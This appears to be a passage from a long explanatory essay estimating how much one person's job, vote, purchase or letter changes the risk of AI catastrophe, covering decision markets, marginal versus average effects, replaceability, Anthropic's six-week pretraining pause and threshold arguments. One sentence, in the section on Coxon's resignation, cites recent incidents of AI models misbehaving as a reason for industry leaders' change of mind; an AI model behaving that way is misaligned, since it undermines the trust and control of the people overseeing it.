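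Conditional prices can also be manipulated. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes ways for someone who proposes a plan to raise its conditional price without improving the plan, and concludes that a secure system needs human reviewers.

### Deciding at random

The surest remedy is to make some decisions at random, as in a medical trial. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are refunded and the decision maker is free to choose, and may follow the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip makes the decision. Since bets pay out only when a coin flip made the decision, traders have no reason to consider what the decision would reveal about the world.

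Without some randomness in the choice, nobody can score forecasts about the options not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that this can reward misleading advice, because a forecaster may gain more from some options than from others. According to *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), they proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen for a decision market to always reward honest forecasts.

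*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how to arrange the payments. Traders get no refunds, and each winning contract pays $1 divided by the probability with which its option was chosen. Suppose the higher-priced coin is chosen 95 percent of the time and the other coin 5 percent. If coin B is always-heads, its contract pays about $1.05 in 95 percent of cases, which averages $1. If it is always-tails, the buyer loses everything. The contract is therefore worth 59 cents on average. Coin A's contract is worth more, even though the announcement still arrives before trading ends.

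But this method requires the decision maker to sometimes choose an option that the forecasts rate as worse. A government would occasionally have to reject a safety law it believed in, or pass one it thought harmful, and traders would have to trust it to do so. Dynomight would not want NATO to decide on no-fly zones this way.

Hanson's less harmful version is to randomly reject 5 percent of the proposals that would otherwise have passed, because skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. The bets would then have to count only after a random rejection, because ordinary rejections could otherwise far outnumber random ones. If a proposal has an 80 percent chance of approval, 20 percent of cases end in an ordinary rejection and only 4 percent in a random one.

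Traders also have little reason to research a question if they expect a refund 19 times out of 20. Dynomight's answer is to take bets on a hundred expensive experiments at once, run five chosen at random and settle the bets on those five. The organizer then refunds the other bets and uses the prices from those markets to decide which of the remaining experiments to fund. This would suit a donor with a hundred possible AI safety grants much better than a government considering one treaty.

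Some researchers are trying to avoid randomness altogether. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) addresses the incentive that forecasters rewarded for accuracy have to steer people toward actions with predictable results. Hudson proves that scoring several forecasters against one another, so that one's gain is another's loss, removes this incentive. Hudson's experiments used only a toy environment. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes having experts forecast something observable that stands in for the consequences of each option, so that their pay no longer depends on which option is chosen. For AI catastrophe, most of the effort would go into finding such a stand-in.

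### Applying this to one engineer

Almost no markets concern one private person's choice of job, and a market on the engineer's move would be useless even if people traded in it. Averting 3 microdooms should change the price of a $1 contract by 0.0003 cents. If prices move in steps of one cent, the smallest possible change is more than 3,000 times as large as that effect. Real prices are also less precise than one cent, because long-term bets tie up money. The Manifold newsletter notes that traders have even less reason to correct a price when their bets are likely to be refunded.

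Even perfectly precise market prices would mislead the engineer, because the engineer's reasons for moving are related to the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that next year's AI models are equally likely to look alarming or reassuring. The risk of catastrophe is 11 percent if they look alarming and 9 percent if they look reassuring, and the engineer has a 60 percent chance of moving in the alarming case and a 40 percent chance in the reassuring case. Leaving aside anything the engineer achieves, the risk is 10.2 percent given that the engineer moves and 9.8 percent given that the engineer stays. The move therefore appears to add 4,000 microdooms, which would hide the 3 it averts.

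The engineer can avoid this error more easily than a trader can. Once the engineer has seen the new models, deciding to move reveals nothing more about how alarming they look, so the engineer can hold that knowledge fixed and compare the two jobs. (Some decision theorists think that a person's own choice can still count as evidence about what other people will do.)

Random selection could help answer smaller questions, such as how much a training program helps someone's career. A program with more good applicants than places could admit some by lottery, then compare their later work with the work of those who lost the lottery. The comparison would measure jobs and research rather than catastrophes, but it would give the engineer some evidence about the early steps behind the 1 in 1,000 figure.

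## One person's share of a group's effect

The engineer can also start with how much the whole field of AI safety lowers the risk, then estimate how much one more researcher would add. Dividing the field's effect by the number of people in it usually gives too large an answer.

### Average and marginal effects

A group's average effect is its total effect divided by its size. Its marginal effect is what one more person or dollar adds, and someone deciding whether to join needs this second figure. A town's first doctor saves many more lives than its twentieth, so the average doctor there does much more good than a twenty-first would.

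In a table published in 2022, someone considering a career in AI safety confused the average effect per person with the effect of adding one more person. For scenarios where safety work might plausibly matter, the table gave the field a 10 percent chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen. They divided that 10 percent by the number of people expected to work in the field. A commenter objected that this gave an average, because 500 people would probably have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have.

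The author accepted this and added a correction based on how much the field would lose if it were half the size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have a 10 percent chance of averting disaster and 500 would have an 8 percent chance. The average effect is 100 in a million per person, but the second 500 add only 2 percentage points, or 40 in a million each. If each person adds a constant percentage less than the one before, the thousandth adds about 18 in a million, less than a fifth of the average.

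Another commenter doubted that anyone could work out the true curve, which might have stretches where each newcomer adds *more* than the last. A young field could well have such a stretch, such as when it needs a certain number of experienced people before it can train anyone else. It is harder to think of examples in mature fields.

### The microdoom models

The 2023 post that valued a microdoom at $40 million used three simple models of the AI safety field, based on an assumed size of 350 people.

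In the first model, a field of n people lowers the risk by

R × ln n / ln N,

where N is the field's ideal size, R is the reduction it would achieve at that size, and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the field then lowers the risk by the same amount, so going from 100 people to 200 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. The marginal effect is the slope of this curve:

R / (n ln N).

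The post set R at 20 percentage points and N at 100,000, whose natural logarithm is about 11.5. With 350 people, the result is 0.20 / (350 × 11.5), or about 49 microdooms for each additional career.

| Model | Assumption | Microdooms averted per person |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | A field of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 points | 49 |
| Linear | Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would lower it by 10 points | 10 |
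| Skewed | The existing 350 lower it by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90 percent of the good | Median 31, mean 286 |

The linear figure is 10 percentage points divided by the 9,650 people who would have to join. The skewed model's mean is 10 points divided by the 350 people already there, so it is an average effect and isn't comparable with the other two figures. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people lower the risk by 10.2 points, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is almost six times the 49 that the next person would add. Most of the apparent disagreement between that 49 and the skewed model's 286 comes from comparing a marginal effect with an average one.

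In the skewed model, the 35 most productive people avert about 2,570 microdooms each, while the other 315 avert about 32 each. (The post's median of 31 seems slightly high, since an exact calculation gives about 25.) The 2022 table's author argued that newcomers who don't know where they will fall should use the mean, because an expected value has to include the small chance of being exceptional. They can revise the figure after a few years in the field, when they know more. That is right, but few applicants know nothing about their abilities, and anyone who can rule out being one of the 35 should use a number close to 32.

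In the logarithmic model, raising the ideal workforce from 100,000 to 10 million lowers a newcomer's marginal effect only from 49 to about 35 microdooms. The current size of the field matters more. A count in September 2025 found about 1,100 people in the field, roughly 600 of them in technical work, and that size lowers the marginal effect to 16 microdooms. The technical side was growing by about 21 percent a year. If the whole field grows that fast, the marginal effect falls by about a sixth every year.

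R is the most doubtful input because nobody has measured how much risk any number of safety researchers can remove. The post also assumed an overall risk above 20 percent. At $40 million per microdoom, 16 microdooms would make one additional career worth more than $600 million, which is another reason to doubt R.

### A student's calculator

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to decide between AI safety research and starting a company to earn money for charity. With a lot of help from Anthropic's model Claude, the student built a spreadsheet that multiplies three things:

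reduction in risk × people at stake × cost of saving a life by other means.

The result is the donation to global health charities that would do as much good as the career. These are the main inputs.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed, wrongly, to the forecasting group Samotsvety |
| Share of the risk removed by each doubling of all research so far | 5% | A comment on the 2022 table |
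| Working years before general AI arrives | 3.6 | A forecast of about 2033 |
| Student's output, in average researcher-years | 1.7, out of 15,000 for the field | Data on Norwegian academics |
| Share of the work that nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgment |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates and two guesses |
| Cost of saving a life | $4,000 | GiveWell, a charity evaluator |

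The output figure is low because the student counts a beginner as 0.3 of an average researcher for two years and as 0.7 after that. The 90 billion includes future generations. With 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2 percent chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, the expected number of future people is about 165 billion. The student assumes that only half of AI catastrophes would be permanent, so the total is half of 165 billion plus the 8 billion people alive now, or about 90 billion.

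The student estimated that the career was equivalent to $13.6 million in donations. The student then allowed for the possibility that AI will soon either kill everyone or end poverty, so that a child saved today would have been saved anyway. This reduced the value of a donated dollar to 74 cents, which raised the equivalent donation to $18.4 million, or $5.1 million a year for 3.6 years.

This seemingly enormous effect corresponds to a tiny change in probability. At $4,000 each, $13.6 million would save 3,400 lives, and 3,400 out of 90 billion is about 0.04 microdooms. Counting only people alive today would have reduced the student's $5.1 million a year to about $450,000. Multiplying the inputs in the table gives only about half of the 0.04 microdooms, so the spreadsheet probably contains a factor that the student's explanation leaves out.

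The result is proportional to most of the inputs. Lowering the chance of catastrophe to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent cuts it to about $2.5 million a year. The student reported that lowering the effect of each doubling from 5 to 3 percent cuts it to $1 million, though a proportional change would give $3.1 million. Because the inputs are multiplied together, one skeptical belief can be enough to reject AI safety work, although the student concluded that a person would have to hold many at once. If today's research turns out to be useless for controlling much more capable systems, the result is close to zero whatever the other inputs are.

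In May 2026 the student published a correction. A member of Samotsvety had pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate of the risk was 25 percent, not 0.75 percent, and that a forecast dated January 2026 was from January 2023. The student couldn't remember where the 0.75 percent had come from, warned that other figures were probably wrong too, and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. Using 25 percent would multiply the result by 33, to about $170 million a year and 1.3 microdooms, so the mistake had understated the value of AI safety work. An error this large in a figure attributed to a reputable group also gives reason to doubt the inputs that had no such source.

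The student says that two of the most influential inputs, the effect of doubling research and the chance per generation that something other than AI ends humanity, have no empirical basis. The 30 percent figure has hardly any more support. The student's evidence for it was that applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. This might mean that good researchers are hard to find, but it might equally mean that more and more people are competing for each job, in which case anyone who turns one down is easy to replace.

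Several readers also questioned the comparison with global health. Someone who already believes in the danger could donate to AI safety instead, and one reader thought that far less than $1 million a year would then match the career's impact. The student had chosen global health to persuade people who doubt the danger, which is reasonable for that audience. But for the student's own decision, the next-best alternative was a successful company whose profits could pay several researchers.

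### If I don't, someone else will

Replaceability, the extent to which someone else would have done the same thing, takes only a short formula. Let v be what a person would achieve in a job, f the chance that the employer would otherwise fill it, and w what the substitute would achieve. The difference made is

v − f × w.

The student's 30 percent could mean that the employer finds an equally good substitute 70 percent of the time, or that the employer always finds one who is 70 percent as good.

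The formula leaves out what the runner-up does after missing out on the job. If the runner-up joins another safety team, the field has gained a person, and a model that adds one researcher to the total is about right. If the runner-up goes back to ordinary software work, the field gains no one, and the newcomer adds only the difference in quality between the two. The newcomer's effect therefore depends on what limits the field's growth. A newcomer adds a lot if good people are scarce, but mostly displaces someone if the limit is the number of salaries that donors will pay for.

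The same subtraction applies to a capabilities job, meaning one that makes AI systems more powerful. People who consider such work dangerous sometimes take it anyway, arguing that the company would otherwise hire someone less skilled and less worried about safety. They also argue that colleagues influence one another, so a company will become less cautious if cautious people avoid it. If they are right that they are replaceable, they do little harm by building the technology, but they would also do little good by quitting.

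Jacob Coxon had such a job at Anthropic. Kim writes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon was a researcher in *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, and left before receiving stock options. If Anthropic soon replaced Coxon with someone as capable, the resignation hardly slowed its model training.

The publicity may have mattered more. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* calls the resignation the latest trigger for a debate about slowing down. Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay arguing for slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI expressed support. But Amodei might have written the same essay without Coxon. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had resigned with a similar warning shortly before, and Business Standard attributes the leaders' change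 of mind partly to recent incidents of AI models misbehaving.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) wrote the standard discussion of the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". He observes that few people find it convincing in the worst cases, but that it is very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences. One of his cases is a job developing chemical weapons. It would be better if nobody took such jobs, but turning one down seems pointless when the laboratory will hire the next applicant.

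*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of ethics course notes from Pomona College, explains that Glover separates actions that make no difference from those that make a very small one. People often dismiss the second kind because of what Glover calls a size illusion. A donation to famine relief leaves the famine about as bad as before, but it may save somebody's life. Averting one microdoom looks negligible for the same reason.

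Glover's best-known example has 100 bandits and 100 villagers, each villager with a lunch of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, nobody would notice the loss of any single bean, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, or one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility, which in effect assigns everyone the average share.

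The principle doesn't settle the case of the weapons job, because the laboratory gets its work done whether or not a particular person takes the job, so Glover looks for side effects. One is a "spiral", in which one person's choice changes what other people do, which changes what still others do. Refusing a job can also make it easier for the next person to resist pressure. If Coxon's posts had any effect, it was of this kind.

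Glover thinks that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much, because the answer depends on how one describes "that". It would be terrible if everyone took weapons jobs, but it might be an improvement if everyone took only the weapons jobs that a more reckless person would otherwise fill. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), Glover also discusses keeping the argument secret, because people would use bad versions of it to excuse terrible behavior. An employee who finds the argument persuasive should at least notice that accepting it also lets them keep a large salary.

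### When a whole company slows down

Companies are partly replaceable too. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve its security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) gives a median delay of 2 to 3 days, less than 10 percent of six weeks, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

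Anthropic's other research continues, which shortens the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up part of the delay, but by no means all of it. Lifland also points to the continuing research, so rivals don't account for the whole reduction in the delay.

Competitors can further reduce the effect of a delay at one company, because the world reaches a dangerous capability when the *first* company does. Suppose Anthropic would get there on June 1 and a competitor on June 11. If Anthropic slips by six weeks, the world gets there only ten days later. If the competitor was already ahead, Anthropic's delay makes no difference to the date. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For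 Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Anthropic led by two months, a six-week slip would delay the capability by the full six weeks, but if it led by two weeks, the delay would be only two weeks.

A delay can also be more effective if rivals slow down in response. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If the leading companies slow down, the others have less to copy. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a pause that a company abandons if competitors don't join it. The company would risk losing some time for a chance to get everyone to slow down.

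Amodei makes a related argument about good practices in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies then became more interested in those practices. This is plausible, but Amodei's company depends on its being true.

Repeating a small delay may help more than a single long one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to test a rule requiring developers to wait before using each new AI model for research. In their test, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days because it slowed every round of progress.

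An Anthropic employee who argued for the six-week delay should therefore count the 2 to 3 days rather than the six weeks. Even that could matter a lot. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point (an invented figure), two and a half days would lower it by 68 microdooms. But the employee and the others who argued for the delay can't each take credit for all 68.

### Dividing the credit

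The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953, divides a group's result so that the shares add up to the total. It supposes that the members join one at a time, works out what each adds on arrival, and averages this over every possible order. For two people, A and B, there are only two orders, so A's share is

½ × (what A achieves alone) + ½ × (what both achieve − what B achieves alone).

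Suppose a researcher and a donor together avert 10 microdooms, and neither could have averted any alone. Each made a difference of 10, so their individual differences add up to 20. If instead either could have averted all 10 alone, then neither made any difference, given what the other did, and the sum is zero. The Shapley value gives them 5 each in both cases.

Some people think the Shapley value is also the better number for making decisions. Suppose the researcher and the donor can avert 10 microdooms only by working together, but each could avert 6 by doing something else. If each assumes that the other will take part, each compares 10 with 6 and joins. Together they then avert 10 microdooms when they could have averted 12 separately. If they had instead compared their Shapley values of 5 with 6, both would have chosen the alternative.

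But if the donor has already paid and can't get the money back, the researcher is choosing between 10 and 6, and a share of 5 is the wrong number to use. The pair's mistake in the first case was to decide separately. If they had treated the partnership as a single action and subtracted what they would otherwise achieve, they would have found that it loses 2 microdooms. Shapley values are useful for sharing a prize, or for stopping two charities from both reporting the same success. Someone choosing a job when everyone else's plans are more or less settled should use the difference their own choice makes.

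Interchangeable people all have the same Shapley value, so it equals the average effect per person. In the logarithmic model, each of the 1,100 people in AI safety would get credit for about 110 microdooms, seven times what the next person to join would add.

### The engineer's share

The engineer's scenario table came to 3 microdooms averted, based on a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing useful work in the contested worlds. Suppose the engineer now realizes that this figure describes the work alone and ignores the next candidate on the employer's list. Using the student's 30 percent, the 3 microdooms become 0.9, or 7,200 expected present lives. (If the 1 in 1,000 had already allowed for the other candidate, this step would count the same person twice.)

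The logarithmic model gives 16 microdooms, almost 18 times as much. Part of the gap comes from replaceability. The model adds a whole person to the field, but the engineer may only be taking a job that someone else would have filled. Multiplying by 30 percent to account for this lowers the estimate from 16 to 4.7.

Much of the rest comes from R. When the engineer adjusted the scenario table to match a forecast of 10 percent, the contested worlds contained only about 8 percentage points of risk, and safety work can't remove more than that. With R at 8 points instead of 20, the model gives 6.3 microdooms, or 1.9 after allowing for the other candidate. The model also treats the engineer as an average researcher from the first day. If the engineer produces 30 percent as much, as the student assumed for beginners, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

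The two methods now give similar answers, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because both use the same guess of 30 percent and several of the other numbers are invented. The engineer can at least improve on that guess by asking the hiring manager, who will know how many of the finalists would have been nearly as good and what happened the last time somebody turned down an offer.

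## Votes, purchases and letters

Far more people can vote, cancel a subscription or write to a legislator than can take a job in AI safety. One such action almost never changes anything, because a single vote rarely decides an election and AI companies rarely revise their plans over one customer. The expected effect can still be substantial, since the action may change the result for everyone in the rare case where it matters.

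### The threshold argument

Suppose a supplier changes its order only once for every T sales, and then by about T units. A customer who has no idea how many other people will buy has a 1 in T chance of triggering the change, so the expected effect of one purchase is

(1/T) × T = 1 unit.

This equals the average effect of all the purchases, whatever T is.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but one in 25 causes a farm to raise another 25 chickens, so the expected effect of each purchase is one more chicken raised. More precisely, a purchase's effect depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If exactly 50 people buy a chicken, each of them makes a difference, because without any one of them the butcher would order one crate fewer. If 67 people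 buy one, no single purchase changes the order. A customer who can't predict the total still has about a 1 in 25 chance that it will be a multiple of 25 and that their purchase will make a difference.

Signatures can work the same way. If journalists round a count down to the nearest hundred, as they may have done with the letter from AI company employees, one more signature has a 1 in 100 chance of raising the published figure by 100.

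### Buffers in the supply chain

The argument fails if people have good reason to think they are nowhere near a threshold. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Sales have never come close to 18,001, so the chance that one purchase triggers the larger print run is far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of the purchase is almost zero. A customer who assumed a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 more shirts would wrongly put the expected effect at one shirt.

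Budolfson thinks real supply chains resemble Richard's business. Shops throw meat away or sell it for dog food, and ranchers tend to raise as many cattle as they can afford, whatever the current price of beef. Each stage can absorb a small change in demand before it reaches the farm. Budolfson makes the same point about switching off the lights at home, which a power station can't detect.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replies that buffers move the thresholds but don't remove them. Richard's customers can rule out having an effect only because they know the sales history and the exact trigger. People who buy chicken know neither, and Hedden doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds either. A farm that ignores a small loss this year may also have less to invest next year, or may eventually leave the business.

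The most detailed reply, *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022), starts with what happens when many people change their behavior. An empirical estimate implies that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. (The number is below a million because higher prices would discourage other buyers.) The effects of the million purchases, taken one after another, must add up to 760,000, so they can't all be negligible. A million purchases spread over a week amount to fewer than three extra chickens per supermarket. It would be strange if the first purchase had almost no expected effect while later ones, mostly in distant shops, had a large one.

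Their second argument allows for large buffers. Suppose a shopper's best guess is that Americans will buy 9.6 billion chickens this year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Production might respond to demand in sudden jumps, but the shopper can't tell whether the next purchase falls just before a jump or in a long stretch where production stays the same. Averaging over these possibilities brings the expected effect of one purchase close to the large-scale average. On these assumptions, Isaacs and colleagues estimate the expected effect at 0.68 chickens or more.

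They also show that waste alone doesn't stop a purchase from affecting how many chickens are farmed. A shop that always orders a thousand more than it expects to sell still orders one fewer when it expects to sell one fewer. If only one message in ten gets from the shop to the wholesaler, and one in ten from there to the farm, a single purchase has a hundredth of the effect it would otherwise have. But the combined effect of a million purchases would also be a hundredth as large, and studies of the market would have detected that.

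Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone can't establish that one person has the average effect. But the replies give a workable method. One can estimate how much a large change in behavior achieves, divide by the number of people, and reduce the answer only if there is specific evidence that the threshold is far away. Economists have measured the effect of large changes in chicken purchases, but nobody has made the equivalent measurement for most actions that bear on AI.

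### The chance that one vote decides

Voters do have evidence about the threshold, because they can read polls. The effect of a vote is

P(the vote is decisive) × (risk if one side wins − risk if the other side wins).

The first factor depends heavily on how predictable the result is. Suppose 100,000 people vote, and each independently has exactly a 51 percent chance of choosing yes. The chance of a tie is about 1 in 200 billion. If the true level of support could instead be anywhere from 46 to 56 percent, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 10,000. Budolfson compares supply chains to elections in which voters reliably know who is ahead, so one vote has almost no chance of deciding the result. Polls are seldom that reliable in a close race.

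*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) used state polls to simulate the 2008 US presidential election 10,000 times. For each state, it multiplied the chance that the state's electoral votes would be needed to win by the chance that the state would be tied in that case. California had an 18 percent chance of being needed and, if it was, a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie. New Hampshire had less than a 1 percent chance of being needed, but a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie if it was.

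In the 2008 US presidential election, a vote in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the outcome. The national average was 1 in 60 million, and in New York, California and Texas the chance was closer to 1 in a billion. Gelman (1998) also reported a chance of 1 in 10 million for close national elections such as that of 1992.

Recounts need not change the expected effect of a vote, though people sometimes object that a one-vote margin would lead to a recount, so no single vote ever decides anything. Suppose a side's chance of winning after a recount falls steadily from certainty, when it leads the first count by 500 votes, to zero, when it trails by 500. One extra vote within that range then adds only a thousandth to its chance of winning, but the election is about a thousand times as likely to finish within the range as to end in a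 tie, so the expected effect is the same.

Parfit (1981) calculates the value of a vote by multiplying the average American's benefit from the better candidate by the number of Americans and by the chance that the vote is decisive, then subtracting the cost of voting. With 300 million Americans and a 1 in 60 million chance, a vote is worth five times the average person's benefit before subtracting the cost. If the better president would be worth $1,000 to each American, the vote is worth $5,000 to the country.

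Even with a 1 in a billion chance of deciding the election, the same vote is still worth $300 to other people, which is a lot for an hour in a queue. So it seems too strong to say, as Gelman and colleagues did, that people in states like New York needed some reason to vote other than its effect on who wins. Gelman (2016) later added that one vote in a safe state might change the rounded national result from 50–50 to 51–49 and so affect how legitimate the winner looks.

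### A ballot measure on AI

Imagine a state ballot measure that would require independent safety audits of the most capable AI systems. All the figures below are invented.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of voters | 10 million |
| Expected result | A tie, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points in the final margin |
| Effect on existential risk if the measure helps | 100 microdooms averted |
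| Effect if it backfires | 100 microdooms added |
| Voter's confidence that it helps | 80 percent |

Eight percent of 10 million is 800,000 votes. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the chance that one vote decides the result is about 0.4 ÷ 800,000, or 1 in 2 million. The expected benefit of passing the measure is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 microdooms, so voting for it averts

60 ÷ 2,000,000 = 0.00003 microdooms.

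If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that comes to 0.24 expected present lives, equivalent at $5,000 a life to a donation of about $1,200 to health charities. (Some people would ignore a 1 in 2 million chance altogether, and others would count the votes of people who reason as they do.)

The estimate of 100 microdooms is the weakest assumption. It has to account for the chance that a court strikes the measure down, that companies move their work to another state, or that the audits find nothing. If the true figure is one microdoom, the vote is equivalent to $12.

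The closeness of the race also matters a lot. If polls gave one side a lead of 20 percentage points, the normal distribution would put the chance of a decisive vote at about 1 in 45 million, making the vote worth about $50. But that distribution is unreliable for lopsided races. When Gelman and colleagues replaced it with one that allows for more surprises, their estimate for the District of Columbia rose from 5 × 10⁻⁸⁵ to 2 × 10⁻¹², while the estimate for Ohio hardly changed.

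A voter is more likely to be decisive in a smaller election. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found from American and European election results that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters. Each voter on a city measure with 100,000 voters would therefore be about 100 times as likely to be decisive as in the state vote, so the measure would be equally worthwhile with only a hundredth of the effect on AI.

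Organizers can affect an election much more than they could by voting alone. In New Mexico in 2008, getting 1,000 more supporters to the polls would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of changing who became president.

### Offsetting an AI subscription

In 2025 an AI safety donor who subscribed to Claude tried to work out how much a customer would have to donate to cancel the harm of paying an AI company. The reasoning was that revenue helps the company to raise money, that it spends the money on building more powerful AI, and that this brings a catastrophe closer. The donation needed for each dollar of subscription is

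rise in valuation × share raised as new funding × cost of offsetting the whole industry ÷ industry spending.

| Input | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the company's valuation per dollar of revenue | Around $7 | A typical startup in 2025; investors valued Anthropic at 36 times revenue |
| New funding as a share of valuation | 5 to 20 percent | Data on startups |
| AI companies' spending in 2026 | $66 billion | Funds raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI |
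| Yearly cost of offsetting the industry's harm | 10 to 100 times current safety spending of $30 million to $100 million | The donor's judgment |

The donor entered ranges for uncertain inputs, and the average result was $0.87 donated per dollar spent, or about $17 a month for a $20 subscription. The median was $0.06. Central values of $7, 10 percent and $1.7 billion give about $0.02, while the highest figure mentioned for every uncertain input gives $1.09. The $0.87 average therefore comes mainly from unlikely combinations in which several inputs are very high at once. The mean is still the right average for an expected value, but it depends on how far the donor extended the ranges.

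The figure of $66 billion for annual spending doesn't follow from the donor's assumptions. The three companies had raised about $63 billion, and the donor assumed that this was half of the industry's total and would last 18 months. Those assumptions imply that the industry spends $84 billion a year. Using that figure instead lowers the 87 cents to 68 cents.

The valuation step is a more serious problem. Investors who pay 36 times revenue are mostly paying for growth they already expect, so another dollar of revenue may add much less than $36 to the valuation. The model also leaves out the subscription payment itself. The company can spend whatever is left after the cost of serving the customer, without raising any money.

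The donor admits that the cost of offsetting is a guess. The donor assumes that enough money could make AI safe, and calls this assumption clearly false but necessary for the calculation. If offsetting cost ten times as much, the donation would be ten times as large.

If losing $100 million in revenue would make an AI company spend $70 million less, and nobody can predict its revenue to within a few hundred dollars, it is reasonable to estimate that each dollar a customer stops paying reduces the company's spending by 70 cents on average. This applies even though no company would notice a single cancellation. The effect would be smaller if AI companies were short of chips instead of money, because another customer would use the computing power that the first one gave up, just as a farm might find a new buyer for its chickens. Lower revenue could still reduce what the company bids for chips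 later.

What the customer does instead may matter more than any of this. Someone who cancels ChatGPT and pays the same amount for a rival service does not reduce the industry's total revenue. The effect of the ChatGPT boycott described earlier on industry spending therefore depends on how many participants stopped paying for AI altogether.

The model does not include an estimate of how much risk the industry creates, but one is needed to compare a subscription with other actions. Suppose a year of AI spending adds one percentage point to the risk (another invented figure) and each dollar of subscription leads to 70 cents of extra spending. A $240 annual subscription then pays for $168 of the industry's $66 billion and adds about 0.000025 microdooms, or 0.2 expected present lives. That is close in size to the effect of the vote on the ballot measure. About 35,000 people would have to give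 up AI subscriptions for a year to match the 0.9 microdooms that the engineer averts by changing jobs.

The donor decided to give a dollar for every dollar spent on Claude because one-to-one was a round number. The donor noted that paying Anthropic might do good if it is the least dangerous company, in which case there would be nothing to offset.

### Letters to legislators

A letter affects the law only if it changes a legislator's vote and that vote changes the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 letters would make a legislator 10 percentage points more likely to support the AI audit bill, and that there is a 1 in 50 chance that the bill passes or fails by that legislator's vote. The average letter then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the legislator's vote and a 1 in 500,000 chance of changing the law. With the same 60 microdooms at stake, the average letter saves about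 one expected present life, four times as many as voting in the referendum.

The estimate depends on the 10 points, which a campaign could measure by choosing at random which legislators its supporters write to, then comparing the votes of legislators who were sent letters with the votes of those who weren't. An organization promoting net-zero policies used a similar design when it invited 5,298 local politicians in six Western countries to a webinar and included data on local opinion about climate change in only some of the invitations. But getting a politician interested in a webinar is much easier than changing a vote on a law.

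Letters could be influential because politicians are often wrong about what the public thinks. In an interview published by the Niskanen Center, the researcher Alex Furnas discusses studies in which American politicians and congressional staff thought the public was more conservative than it was. The interviewer noted that Furnas's own results gave less support to that pattern but did confirm that people's own opinions bias their picture of the public. A legislator who wrongly assumes that constituents don't care about AI can learn something from the first few dozen letters but much less from the thousandth. The average effect per letter would then overstate the effect of adding one to a large campaign.

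People who write letters are also unrepresentative of the public, so a legislator who knows this may ignore them. A protest has the same weakness, though it can reach people who will never read a letter to Congress.

### Why one person's part looks too small

People seem to consider individual action less worthwhile than the arithmetic justifies. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments in which people often thought an action worthwhile for a group but not for an individual, even when the expected cost-benefit ratio was the same. *Does One Person Make a Difference?*, which appears to be a later version of the research, covers 13 experiments with 8,402 participants.

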